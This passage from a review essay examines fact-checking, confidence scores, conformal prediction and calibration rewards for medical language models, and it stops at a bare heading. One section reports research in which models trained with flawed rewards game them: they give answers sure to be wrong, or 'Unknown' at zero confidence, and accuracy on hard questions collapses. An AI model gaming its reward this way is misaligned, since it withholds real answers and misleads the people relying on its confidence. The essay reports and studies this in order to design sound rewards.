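Chung and colleagues compare the first two columns and suggest that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician. But it is easier to agree with a consensus than with another individual, because the majority vote removes many individual mistakes. If two of three clinicians agree and the third does not, two of the three pairs disagree, but only one of the three clinicians disagrees with the majority. Clinicians therefore disagree with the consensus about half as often as with each other.

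On this fairer comparison, VeriFact was about as good as a clinician on sentences but worse on single claims. The comparison slightly favours the clinicians, because each clinician's own vote helped decide the consensus.

The final study tested more models as judges. Its accompanying dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), includes verdicts from nine open models on a slightly smaller set of 13,070 statements. HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports a best agreement with clinicians of 93.2%, close to the 94% calculated for an average clinician.

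### What high agreement can hide

High agreement was easy to achieve because most claims in the Llama summaries were correct. The agreement statistics in the first version of the study imply that clinicians marked about 92% to 94% of single claims as supported. A checker that approved every claim would therefore have agreed with the consensus about as often as VeriFact did, or more often, without finding any errors. A hospital would need to know what share of unsupported claims a checker catches and how many of its warnings are false.

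Those numbers are hard to establish because clinicians often disagree about errors. Among claims that at least one clinician marked "not supported", agreement between clinicians was only 34%. When two of the three clinicians agree and the third differs, only one of the three pairs agrees, which gives 33% agreement. So all three rarely marked a claim "not supported", and the consensus on errors often came from a two-to-one vote.

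VeriFact did worse on summaries written by doctors. Its agreement with the consensus on single claims was 79.2%, even when the researchers combined "not supported" and "not addressed" into one verdict. The doctors had talked to patients and colleagues and had seen notes that were missing from the dataset, so they could write true statements that the available record didn't support. Chung and colleagues expect the same problem when a doctor adds new information to a model's draft.

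VeriFact also treats the record as true. If an old note contains a wrong diagnosis that staff later corrected, VeriFact can retrieve that note and use it to approve a false claim. It does not look for omissions.

### Errors that begin with the split

Splitting a sensible sentence into separate claims can produce a false one. One Llama summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions the tests had not found, including an infection around the eye. VeriFact extracted the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, but that test can't show one.

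Models also differ in how many claims they find in the same text. The number varied widely in *FactEHR*, a dataset of 2,168 clinical notes from three hospital systems, where Llama 3 produced fewer and less consistent facts than Gemini. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) reports differences of up to 2.6 times in facts per sentence. If one model finds 10 claims in a text and another finds 26, a single false claim gives an error rate of 10% with the first model and 3.8% with the second.

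*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* avoids part of this problem by having clinicians choose a few key facts in advance and checking the summary for them. This method can find an omission if the missing fact is on the list.

Claims can also be too small to check. A sentence such as "the dose should then be halved" means little without the drug and the reason. *MedSNIP* (2026) therefore merges claims that a reader could not medically verify in isolation, but keeps them separate in doubtful cases.

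Medical advice also mixes facts about the patient with facts about medicine, which need different sources. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) separates the two and checks only the medical claims against references, after rewriting them in general form. An instruction about one 80-year-old becomes a statement about patients with a suspected minor stroke. The check can miss an error if the rewriting drops a relevant detail. In the earlier tetracycline example, a checker might approve "patients with Lyme disease can take tetracycline", and could catch the error only if the claim still mentioned that the patient was pregnant.

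*MedRAGChecker* (2026) brings claim checking closer to POLAR's original task. It writes each claim as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "ibuprofen", "may cause" and "gastrointestinal bleeding", and checks it against both retrieved text and a medical knowledge graph, which is a database of such relations. The text checker gives a probability that the evidence supports the claim, so each claim in a long answer can have its own confidence score. A hospital would still have to test whether those probabilities are calibrated.

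### The cost of checks, and showing the source

Checking every claim with a search requires many model calls. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) ran such checks while training a medical model with reinforcement learning, where the model writes several responses to each question. These responses often repeat the same claims in different words, so the system stored past verdicts and reused them when a new claim had the same meaning. This saves time but repeats any mistake in a stored verdict.

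Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to show the reader where each claim came from. After its pilot, NYU Langone linked every fact in its AI-written summaries to the original note, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Doctors still have to read the note to check a fact, but the link saves them from searching for it.

For advice based on medical literature, a model can quote the passage that supports each claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested this on invented clinical questions. Software checked that each quotation appeared word for word in the cited source, and a language model judged whether the quotation alone fully supported the claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed both checks only 24.9% of the time, largely because it failed to quote accurately. Claude Opus 5 quoted accurately but often left out context that the reader needed to confirm the claim. Text matching can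 catch inaccurate quotations, but it can't detect that an accurate one lacks context.

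## When the medical question is hard or the case incomplete

Retrieval and claim checking take time and money, so some systems use them only when the model's confidence is low. This works if confidence is low on the questions the model would otherwise get wrong. But most tests of confidence scores use exam questions that supply all the necessary facts and that good models usually get right. Doctors are more likely to want help with a rare disease, or with a patient whose test results haven't arrived.

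### Searching only when confidence is low

She, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, tested such a system with Qwen2.5-32B, an open model. The model first answers a multiple-choice question from memory. A program then subtracts the second-highest token probability among the options from the highest. If this margin reaches a threshold, the system keeps the answer. Otherwise it fetches the five most similar documents from a collection, adds them to the prompt, and has the model answer again. For example, if the model gives A 70% and B 20%, the margin is 0.5, so the system searches only if the threshold is higher.

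The study used 500 questions from each of three sets. MedQA has questions from the American medical licensing exam, the medical part of MMLU-Pro covers broader health and biology topics, and MedXpertQA has questions for specialists.

| Question set | Options | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy, always searching | AUROC of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 4 | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical | 3–10 | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
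| MedXpertQA | 10 | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

Searching made little difference to accuracy on the two easier question sets, where the confidence score separated right answers from wrong ones well. On the specialist questions, searching raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points, but the confidence score was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers therefore recommend always searching unless someone has tested the score on the kind of question at hand.

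They tried four other signals on 200 of the specialist questions. Agreement among five sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.522, while the probability of the top option, the entropy of the option probabilities and the model's stated confidence from 1 to 5 each had one of about 0.39. The margin, the top probability and the entropy all come from the same option probabilities, so the five signals amount to about three separate tests.

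Attempts to correct the margin didn't help either. She and colleagues mention five corrections but give results for four, the best of which raised the AUROC from 0.506 to 0.507. Two of the four could not have helped much, because reversing the order of the scores turns 0.506 into 0.494 by definition, and reshaping the scores without changing their order leaves the AUROC as it was. The other two gave more weight to questions that resembled MedQA. This showed that the specialist questions were unfamiliar, but not which of them the model would get wrong.

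### How far to trust the specialist result

The model scored 14.8% on the specialist questions, barely better than the 10% expected from choosing at random among ten options. If it could answer some questions without guessing and picked at random on the rest, the first group would be only about 5% of the questions, and lucky guesses would supply nearly two-thirds of its right answers. No confidence score can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so even a score that ranked every answer in the first group above every guess would have an AUROC of only about 0.68. The measured 0.506 is well below that, but the fall from 0.781 on MedQA partly reflects how few questions the model could answer without guessing.

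The margin's AUROC on MedXpertQA also varies within the paper. It is 0.506 on all 500 questions, 0.391 on the sample of 200 and 0.45 in another comparison. A sample of 200 contains only about 30 right answers, so chance could move the AUROC by about 0.11 in either direction. The low figures are therefore weak evidence for the paper's claim that the model was more confident when it was wrong.

The AUROC measures discrimination, though she and her colleagues call it a measure of calibration, and they report no calibration error. This matters for their conclusion because if the model had low margins on nearly all the specialist questions, a threshold chosen on licensing questions would make the system search for nearly all of them, which would be the right decision even if the AUROC were 0.5. They don't report how large the margins were.

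The paper reports that confidence-based searching reached at most 19% accuracy on the 200 specialist questions, compared with 27% for always searching. The 19% can't be the result at the best threshold, because a threshold of 1 makes the system search almost every time, which should give about 27%. On the full 500 questions, the best threshold was 1, and the two strategies tied at 26.0%.

The recommendation to always search hard questions has better support than the argument about confidence. Searching corrected 66 of the specialist answers and made 13 correct ones wrong. A perfect rule for when to search would have avoided those 13 errors, adding only 2.6 percentage points of accuracy. (The counts imply that always searching gained 10.6 points, slightly less than the published 11.2.) On MedQA, searching corrected 23 answers and made 17 correct ones wrong, a difference that could easily be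 due to chance.

The documents helped much more with MedXpertQA than with MedQA, which is odd because they all came from MedQA's training set. Some of MedXpertQA's specialist questions may closely resemble questions in that training set, which would inflate the gain. A library of specialist literature might have given quite different results. Even when the system always searched, it got about three-quarters of the specialist questions wrong.

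To see whether newer models have the same problem, She and colleagues prompted five of them to state their confidence on 200 questions from each set.

| Model | Accuracy, MedQA | Accuracy, MedXpertQA | AUROC, MedQA | AUROC, MMLU-Pro | AUROC, MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% | 57.5% | 0.869 | 0.649 | 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0% | 45.0% | 0.842 | 0.627 | 0.538 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0% | 31.0% | 0.815 | 0.674 | 0.532 |
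| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% | 41.0% | 0.542 | 0.485 | 0.408 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0% | 30.5% | 0.461 | 0.529 | 0.493 |

She and colleagues say the pattern appears in all five models, but their table supports this for only three. Kimi-K2.6 did slightly better on the specialist questions than on MedQA. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got only eight MedQA questions wrong, so its AUROC of 0.542 could easily be off by 0.2. Qwen3.7-Plus, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.5 also made few errors on MedQA, but their falls are too large for chance to explain. They did much better than guessing on the specialist questions, so lucky guesses explain less of their low AUROC.

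Difficulty doesn't fully explain the drop in AUROC, however. Qwen3.7-Plus was almost as accurate on MMLU-Pro (93.5%) as on MedQA, but its AUROC on MMLU-Pro was already down to 0.649. The comparison shows that a hospital can't assume a confidence score that works on licensing questions will work on specialist ones. It doesn't show that the five models' confidence fails where searching helps most, because it gives no retrieval gains for them.

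### Lists of answers with a guarantee

A system can give a list of possible answers instead of one answer with a score. Conformal prediction builds such lists to contain the right answer a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. This share is called coverage. The method needs a set of calibration cases with known answers.

Testoni and Calixto applied it to exam questions by sampling 20 answers to each one. An option's score is the share of samples that did not choose it. If 17 of the 20 samples choose the right option, it scores 0.15. They computed the right option's score for every calibration question and sorted these scores from smallest to largest. For $n$ calibration questions and an accepted miss rate of $\alpha$, the standard rule sets the threshold at the score in position

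$$r=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration questions and a miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The list for a new question includes every option that scores no higher than this.

The guarantee assumes that the new question comes from the same source as the 99 others. Its right option is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order of scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) also gives an upper limit on coverage, $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$, which is 91% in this example. That limit requires scores without ties, but scores based on 20 samples have many ties.

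The argument holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a poor model produces longer lists. But with fewer than nine calibration cases, $r$ is larger than $n$ and the list has to include every option, which could be a problem for rare diseases.

Testoni and Calixto aimed for 90% coverage on 870 questions from six common specialties.

| Model | Most common answer is right | Coverage of the list | Average options in list | Coverage by specialty |
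|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.7% | 85.5% | 1.08 | 83.3–89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 89.7% | 93.8% | 1.18 | 91.0–96.6% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 79.9% | 90.1% | 1.40 | 86.2–92.4% |

Llama missed the target by more than chance would likely explain, so the calibration questions probably weren't similar enough to the test questions, although both came from the same collection. The differences between specialties are less certain because each specialty had about 145 questions, and coverage could vary by five points through chance alone.

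Repeated errors also limit the method. On 4.6% of the questions, none of Llama's 20 samples gave the right answer. Coverage of 99% would therefore require a threshold so loose that every list included all four options.

### A new specialty or hospital

The guarantee can fail when the new cases differ from the calibration cases. Suppose a hospital calibrates a model on licensing questions, which the model usually gets right and for which most lists contain one option. The hospital then uses the same threshold on specialist questions, which the model gets right 15% of the time. If most lists still contain one option, coverage will be only slightly above 15%. Recalibrating on specialist questions would restore coverage to 90%, but if the model's scores were no better than random, each list would need about nine of the ten options. Lists that long would at least show the doctor that the model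 could not narrow down the answer.

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports such failures in experiments with other medical models. Coverage met its target on images like those used for calibration but missed it on images from a different setting. Another failure occurred when only the mix of diagnoses changed. The paper recommends collecting new calibration data for each setting.

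*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) found a much larger drop. Five models for detecting chronic kidney disease, trained on patients from a hospital in India, had coverage of 80% to 98% on other patients from the same dataset. On 97 patients in Boston, coverage was 21% to 25%. The test was deliberately harsh, because the disease was much less common in Boston and seven of the 24 measurements were missing there. One model gave the same answer for every Boston patient and was right for 23 of the 97, the number who had the disease, so it may have labelled everyone as ill.

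Even when average coverage is right, coverage for some patients can be much lower. If coverage is 95% at one hospital and 85% at another of the same size, the average is 90%. In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in models that predict deaths in intensive care. They set separate thresholds for patients with and without a given measurement, which brought coverage in these groups closer to the target when they pooled the hospitals. When they checked the American hospitals in one dataset separately, the improvement was smaller for two of the three models, and coverage was slightly worse for the third. A hospital therefore has to check coverage on its own patients, and preferably for each group it cares about.

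### Cutting doubtful claims from long answers

A treatment plan has too many possible versions to list, so conformal methods can instead remove doubtful claims from it. A program splits the answer into claims, gives each one a confidence score and deletes those below a threshold. For each calibration answer, the program finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. It then uses the same counting argument to choose a threshold that should leave 90% of new answers with no false claims.

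Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, tested this on answers by GPT-3.5 to several thousand health questions. Filtering with a standard score, based on how often a claim recurs in repeated answers, kept only 24% of the claims on average under the 90% guarantee. A learned combination of four scores raised this to 39%. In one example, the standard filter removed nearly all of the model's answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine.

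The filter also deletes many true claims, such as when to give a second dose, so it reduces hallucinations but adds omissions. That is a poor tradeoff for medical advice if most severe errors are already omissions, as they were in the NOHARM benchmark.

Cherian and colleagues therefore let the guarantee vary. Their method aims to keep at least 70% of the claims in each answer and reports the probability that the remaining text is free of errors, usually between 50% and 85%. It kept almost all of the shingles answer and reported a 63% probability that the remaining text was free of errors. These probabilities matched the measured error rates well, but a doctor would have to accept that more than a third of answers marked 63% contain a false claim.

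Their standard of truth was also weak. GPT-3.5 labeled each claim according to whether a reference answer supported it, and language models had written many of the reference answers. The guarantee covers agreement with those labels, which may differ from medical fact.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found similar problems outside medicine. Strict targets often produced empty answers, which count as free of errors. When they calibrated the filter on GPT-4's claims and used it on another model's, the results could fall below the target. Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones also broke the guarantee. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty.

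Filtering may work better for extracting facts from documents, where a reviewer can look at what the filter rejects. Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, had GPT-4.1 extract items such as drug names and side effects from 1,000 American drug labels. The model got 97.7% of the items right, so a filter that allowed 5% errors overall accepted everything. But only 74.3% of the items about use in children were right. With a separate threshold for each section of the label, the filter rejected every item about use in children and 59.8% of those about drug interactions.

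On radiology reports, Shrestha and Kim set the filter to allow errors in at most 10% of accepted items. It rejected 59.3% of GPT-4.1's items but only 19.6% of Llama 4 Maverick's. The two models were about equally accurate overall, but Llama's confidence scores were more useful. About 12% and 13% of the accepted items were still wrong, so both models missed the target even though the calibration and test items came from the same 100 reports.

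GPT-4.1 was mostly underconfident on the drug labels and overconfident on the radiology reports. Part of this difference may come from how the answers were scored, since another language model judged the drug label answers, while the radiology answers had to match physicians' annotations exactly.

### Confidence while the facts come in

A diagnosis can also be uncertain because the doctor hasn't yet asked the right question. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested how confidence changes as a model learns more about a patient. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 were given between 1% and 100% of each of 583 cases. The cases came from three datasets and were either conversations or written reports. The models had to name a diagnosis without a list of options. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the amount of information.

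The researchers compared 27 confidence scores. GPT-4.1's stated confidence correlated almost perfectly with its accuracy (at least 0.98 on all three datasets), but each correlation compares only six averages, one for each amount of information. A score that just counted the facts supplied would probably do well too. The best version of stated confidence was much less useful for judging a particular diagnosis, with an AUROC of only 0.63 to 0.68.

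Ren and colleagues give examples of how other scores go wrong. Llama's wrong diagnosis of "anticholinergic toxicity" had an average token probability of 0.754, although the model was uncertain about the first token. If a patient has reported only a fever, a model may answer "flu" every time because flu is common, even though many other diseases cause fever.

MedConf checks whether the case contains enough evidence for the diagnosis. The model names a disease, retrieves 15 passages about it and lists its typical symptoms by importance. It then marks each symptom as supported by, contradicted by or missing from what the patient has said, and turns these labels into a score from 0 to 100. In one example, a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model suggests appendicitis. The score is 30 because several decisive symptoms are missing.

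MedConf had an AUROC of 0.672 to 0.796, on average 0.056 higher than the best alternative in each test. When the researchers repeated parts of a conversation in different words without adding facts, MedConf's scores for the same patient varied by about 12% of their average, compared with 48% for stated confidence.

The researchers then used four scores to decide when a model should stop questioning a simulated patient and give a diagnosis.

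| Confidence score | Average utterances per consultation | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 5.2 | 24% |
| Sample agreement | 18.0 | 30% |
| Stated confidence | 25.0 | 36% |
| MedConf | 17.8 | 36% |

Token probability was high from the start, so the model stopped asking questions too soon. With MedConf, the model's diagnoses were as accurate as with stated confidence, with about 30% fewer utterances. These differences depend partly on the stopping threshold, because a stricter one would have made the model ask more questions with any of the scores. A fairer test would compare accuracy at the same consultation length. Even with the two best scores, the model gave the wrong diagnosis in 64% of consultations, after its confidence had passed the threshold.

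## Training a model to state its chance of being right

Most of the confidence scores described so far come from models not trained to report their chance of being right. Developers can train a model to do this with reinforcement learning. The model states a number with each answer, a program checks the answer, and the reward depends on both the number and whether the answer is right. With a well-chosen reward, the model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right.

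### The logarithmic reward

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, compare their method to betting, where a more confident answer is a larger bet. The model answers a question and then gives its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Dividing this by ten gives $q$, and the reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}\ln q & \text{if the answer is right}\\ \ln(1-q) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

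The best possible reward is 0. A right answer at a confidence of 0.9 earns −0.11, and a wrong one earns −2.30.

If the answer has a true chance $p$ of being right, the average reward and its derivative are

$$f(q)=p\ln q+(1-p)\ln(1-q),\qquad f'(q)=\frac{p}{q}-\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The derivative is zero only when $p(1-q)=q(1-p)$, which means $q=p$. The second derivative is negative everywhere, so this point is the maximum. The reward is the pretraining penalty with its sign reversed, applied to the number the model states instead of the tokens it predicts.

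Suppose the model's true chance of being right is 0.7. Stating 0.7 gives it an average reward of −0.61, and stating 0.99 gives it −1.39. An ordinary reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one would average 0.70 whatever chance the model stated, so it would not penalize overconfidence.

Since $\ln 0$ is undefined, the researchers treat a 10 as 0.999 and a 0 as 0.001. A 10 then has a higher expected reward than a 9 only if the chance of being right is above about 98%, while a 9 has a higher expected reward than an 8 from about 85%. Even a perfectly trained model would therefore give a 9 both to a diagnosis with an 86% chance of being right and to one with a 97% chance, which is too coarse for some treatment decisions.

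### Trivia questions and a medical exam

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA. The model wrote each answer first, and training adjusted only the confidence it stated afterward. Accuracy stayed at 63.1%. The table compares the result with other ways of getting a confidence score from the same model.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.346 | 0.586 |
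| Several guesses, each with a probability | 0.161 | 0.667 |
| Token probability | 0.316 | 0.780 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.113 | 0.821 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.019 | 0.817 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 |

The trained model needs only a few extra tokens to state its confidence, whereas sampling requires generating ten answers. The two changes to RLHF that Leng and colleagues proposed did poorly here, with ECEs of 0.33 and 0.36.

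The near-perfect calibration did not hold for every model. Across four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, ECE after training ranged from 0.026 to 0.148, and a probe had a lower ECE for all four. Rewarding Doubt had the better AUROC for three of them.

The researchers then gave the trivia-trained model the licensing questions from MedQA, without any medical training. ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115, and AUROC rose from 0.508 to 0.665. The fall in ECE doesn't by itself show that the model learned which answers to doubt, because it was right about half the time, and stating 50% for every answer would have brought ECE close to 0. The rise in AUROC shows that it did learn something about this, but not much. Bentegeac and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.73 on similar questions from the token probabilities of a closely related model, without any training. The researchers did not test token probability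 on MedQA, so nobody knows which score would have done better on the same questions.

Training also depends on the rule for marking answers right. For trivia, the program marked an answer right if its words overlapped enough with the reference answer (an F1 score above 0.5). Under that rule, "50 mg daily" would count as right when the reference answer is "500 mg daily", because two of the three words match. A model trained on doses this way would learn to be confident in doses that are wrong by a factor of ten.

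### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Rewarding Doubt can't make the answers themselves better, because it trains only the confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train both at once. Their reward is 1 point for a right answer, minus the Brier penalty:

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model reports its true chance $p$ of being right, its average reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability.

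The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Two-thirds of the questions had one or both of the necessary paragraphs removed, so the model often had to work with incomplete information, as a doctor does before test results arrive. A model trained only for right answers reached 63.0% accuracy, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, and gave nearly every answer a confidence above 90%. A model trained with the combined reward reached 62.1% accuracy, with an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69.

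The model was also prompted to discuss what might be wrong with its answer before giving a number. This helped, but the reward had a much larger effect. The model trained with the combined reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without the discussion. Adding the discussion to the model trained without that reward only lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

A separate model trained to judge the answers came close to the combined reward on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66. On mathematics it ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. But it did worse on unfamiliar kinds of question, and running a second large model takes a lot of computation.

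### When giving up pays

Training the answer as well as the stated confidence creates a risk that Rewarding Doubt avoids. A model can always be perfectly calibrated by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong, with a confidence of 0. The table shows the average reward for an honest attempt at four levels of difficulty. Such a wrong answer earns 0 at every level.

| Reward | 90% chance of being right | 70% | 50% | 30% |
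|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic only | −0.33 | −0.61 | −0.69 | −0.61 |
| Brier only | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.21 |
| 1 for a right answer, plus logarithmic | 0.57 | 0.09 | −0.19 | −0.31 |
| 1 for a right answer, plus double Brier | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| 1 for a right answer, plus Brier | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

With either scoring rule alone, a model always does better by giving up than by making an honest attempt. With the third reward, giving up is better whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%, and with the fourth, whenever it is below 50%. An honest attempt is always better only with the last reward.

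In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) generalise this into a test for any proper scoring rule. When the stated confidence is almost zero, a right answer must earn at least as much reward as a wrong one. A reward with a doubled Brier penalty fails this test, because the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one earns 0.

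They trained three small models with different rewards to see whether the models would find these loopholes. The next table gives Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy on questions like those of Damani and colleagues, with some of the paragraphs needed to answer them missing.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers plus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
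| Right answers plus double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right answers plus logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only, or logarithmic only | About 0% | About 0% | About 0% |

The two flawed combinations lost the largest share of their accuracy on hard questions, as expected from the arithmetic. In medicine, the hard questions would be rare diseases and cases with incomplete information. Late in training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. That is better than a false diagnosis, but a model with a 45% chance of naming the right disease is more useful if it names the disease and reports 45%.

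It is hard to predict whether a model will find the loophole. On one set of mathematics problems, both flawed combinations drove accuracy to zero. Accuracy fell slightly on another set and hardly at all on ordinary HotpotQA questions. Damani and colleagues also tried the logarithmic combination, and accuracy fell only from 62.1% to 59.5%. A developer could therefore test a flawed reward on one set of questions, find no problem, and still end up with a model that fails the hard questions in another set.

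Tan and colleagues repaired the logarithmic combination by shrinking its logarithmic part to about a fifth of its original size, which makes an honest attempt worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above roughly 0.5%. Accuracy then stayed close to that of ordinary training on all four question sets.

A reward can pass the test and still give poor results. A hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic rules passes, but it cut accuracy on easy problems in the harder mathematics set from 53% to 33%. The simple Brier combination lowered accuracy on the same problems by about two points. Training could also be unstable. One model often broke the required answer format, and another needed a different training algorithm.

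Rewards that pass can still favor overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on which mistake they penalize more. The models' average confidence mostly shifted as predicted. A hospital more worried about overconfidence could choose a reward that favors underconfidence, but the hybrid, which favors it most, also had the largest loss of accuracy.

### Declining below a threshold the user sets

Ordinary benchmark grading rewards guessing, so Kalai and colleagues proposed telling the model a confidence threshold and penalising wrong answers according to that threshold. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a model this way, with a random threshold $t$ in each prompt. The method failed. The model declined to answer about equally often whatever the threshold, and too often even at a threshold of 0, where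 wrong answers carry no penalty.

The method that worked removed the threshold from the prompt. The model always answers and states a confidence $q$, and a program withholds the answer if $q$ is below the user's threshold. A doctor could set the threshold at 0.9 for a dose and 0.5 for a list of possible diagnoses without retraining the model.

To find the right reward, the researchers averaged over all thresholds. They rescaled the points so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and declining $2t-1$, which leaves the best decision at each threshold unchanged. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the program shows the answer for thresholds up to $q$ and withholds it above, so the average is

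$$\pm q+\int_q^1(2t-1)\,dt=\pm q+q-q^2$$

This reward is $1-(1-q)^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues use the same reward, but they reached it by adding a calibration penalty to a correctness reward rather than by averaging over users with different tolerance for error.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on mathematics. On 100 very hard problems, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.79 after ordinary training and 0.71 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. Its accuracy was 39.5%, slightly above the 36.1% from ordinary training but far below GPT-5's 68%.

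The researchers also trained the model to give a confidence for each step of a solution, to show which part of a long answer needs checking. They knew only whether the final answer was right. One version multiplied the steps' confidences to get a confidence for the whole solution. Ten steps at 80% give 11%, which is appropriately low for a wrong solution, even though 80% may be far too high for its faulty steps. The other version used the lowest confidence among the steps, which pushes the model to identify the weakest one. This version was better at ranking right steps above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for multiplying and 0.62 before training. GPT-5 judged which steps were right, so its mistakes affect these figures.

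In *LoVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extend the logarithmic reward to long factual texts. Their model adds a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence, which they report is 20 times faster than comparing repeated answers. During training, a fact-checking model rates each sentence against evidence. A clinical version would also be trained on the checker's mistakes, such as approving a sentence that recommends a real drug for the wrong patient.

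### Two medical systems for reading images

*CARE* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a confidence reward to questions about medical images. It uses the average token probability of the answer, $C$, as the measure of confidence instead of asking the model for a number. A right answer earns an extra $C$, and a wrong one loses $0.5\,C$.

This reward is not a proper scoring rule. If a model has a 70% chance of being right and states a confidence of $C$, its average bonus is $0.7C-0.5\times0.3C=0.55C$, which is 0.385 at a confidence of 0.7 and 0.55 at a confidence of 1. Stating full confidence gives the highest average bonus whenever the chance of being right is above one in three. The published results look much like what such a reward would produce.

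| Question set | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if confidence were always 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 76.7% | 0.202 | 0.233 |
| SLAKE (mixed, two languages) | 87.3% | 0.115 | 0.127 |
| PathVQA (pathology) | 68.9% | 0.290 | 0.311 |

CARE had the lowest ECE of the seven models compared, mostly because it was the most accurate. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence must have been at least about 97% on all three sets. Du and colleagues report no AUROC and don't compare the same training with and without the confidence bonus, so there is little evidence that the bonus improved calibration.

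The accuracy figures also need careful reading because they match a combination of two differently trained models, one used for questions with a fixed set of answers and the other for open questions. On VQA-RAD, the version that went through both training stages scored 65.8% on fixed-answer questions and 62.0% on open ones, so it can't have scored 76.7% overall.

Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, argue that a model should not express confidence as text. The token probabilities for "pneumonia" measure how likely the model is to write that word, and a written "90%" is also generated text, so neither is directly the probability that the diagnosis is right. Their system receives a list of possible answers with each question, and an added component scores each answer and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The system can choose one diagnosis, judge whether each finding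 is present, or pick a value on a scale. They train it on labelled images with the same logarithmic penalty as pretraining, without reinforcement learning.

For comparison, they trained the same underlying model on the same images to write its answers. They estimated its confidence from how likely it was to write each option.

| Task | ECE, written answers | ECE, OmniMed-Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the organ or tissue class | 0.26 | 0.08 |
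| Findings on chest X-rays | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Counting blood cells | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Measurements from heart and eye images | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Accuracy was about the same, except that the writing model counted cells better. The calibration result for counting means little, because the writing model's estimated confidences did not favour the correct count in any of the 126 test images. The calibration improvement on chest X-rays is large and is based on 2,795 separate judgments.

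The comparison supports only part of the argument because the writing model had no training in confidence. The experiment therefore can't show that written confidence is worse than a direct probability when both are trained. In Rewarding Doubt, trained written confidence reached an ECE of 0.02 on trivia. Tang and Chen also acknowledge that their system had an extra component and more detailed training signals than its rival, and that all the test images came from the same sources as the training images. Like POLAR, their system needs a list of possible answers, so it can't score a discharge summary.

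### From one subject to another

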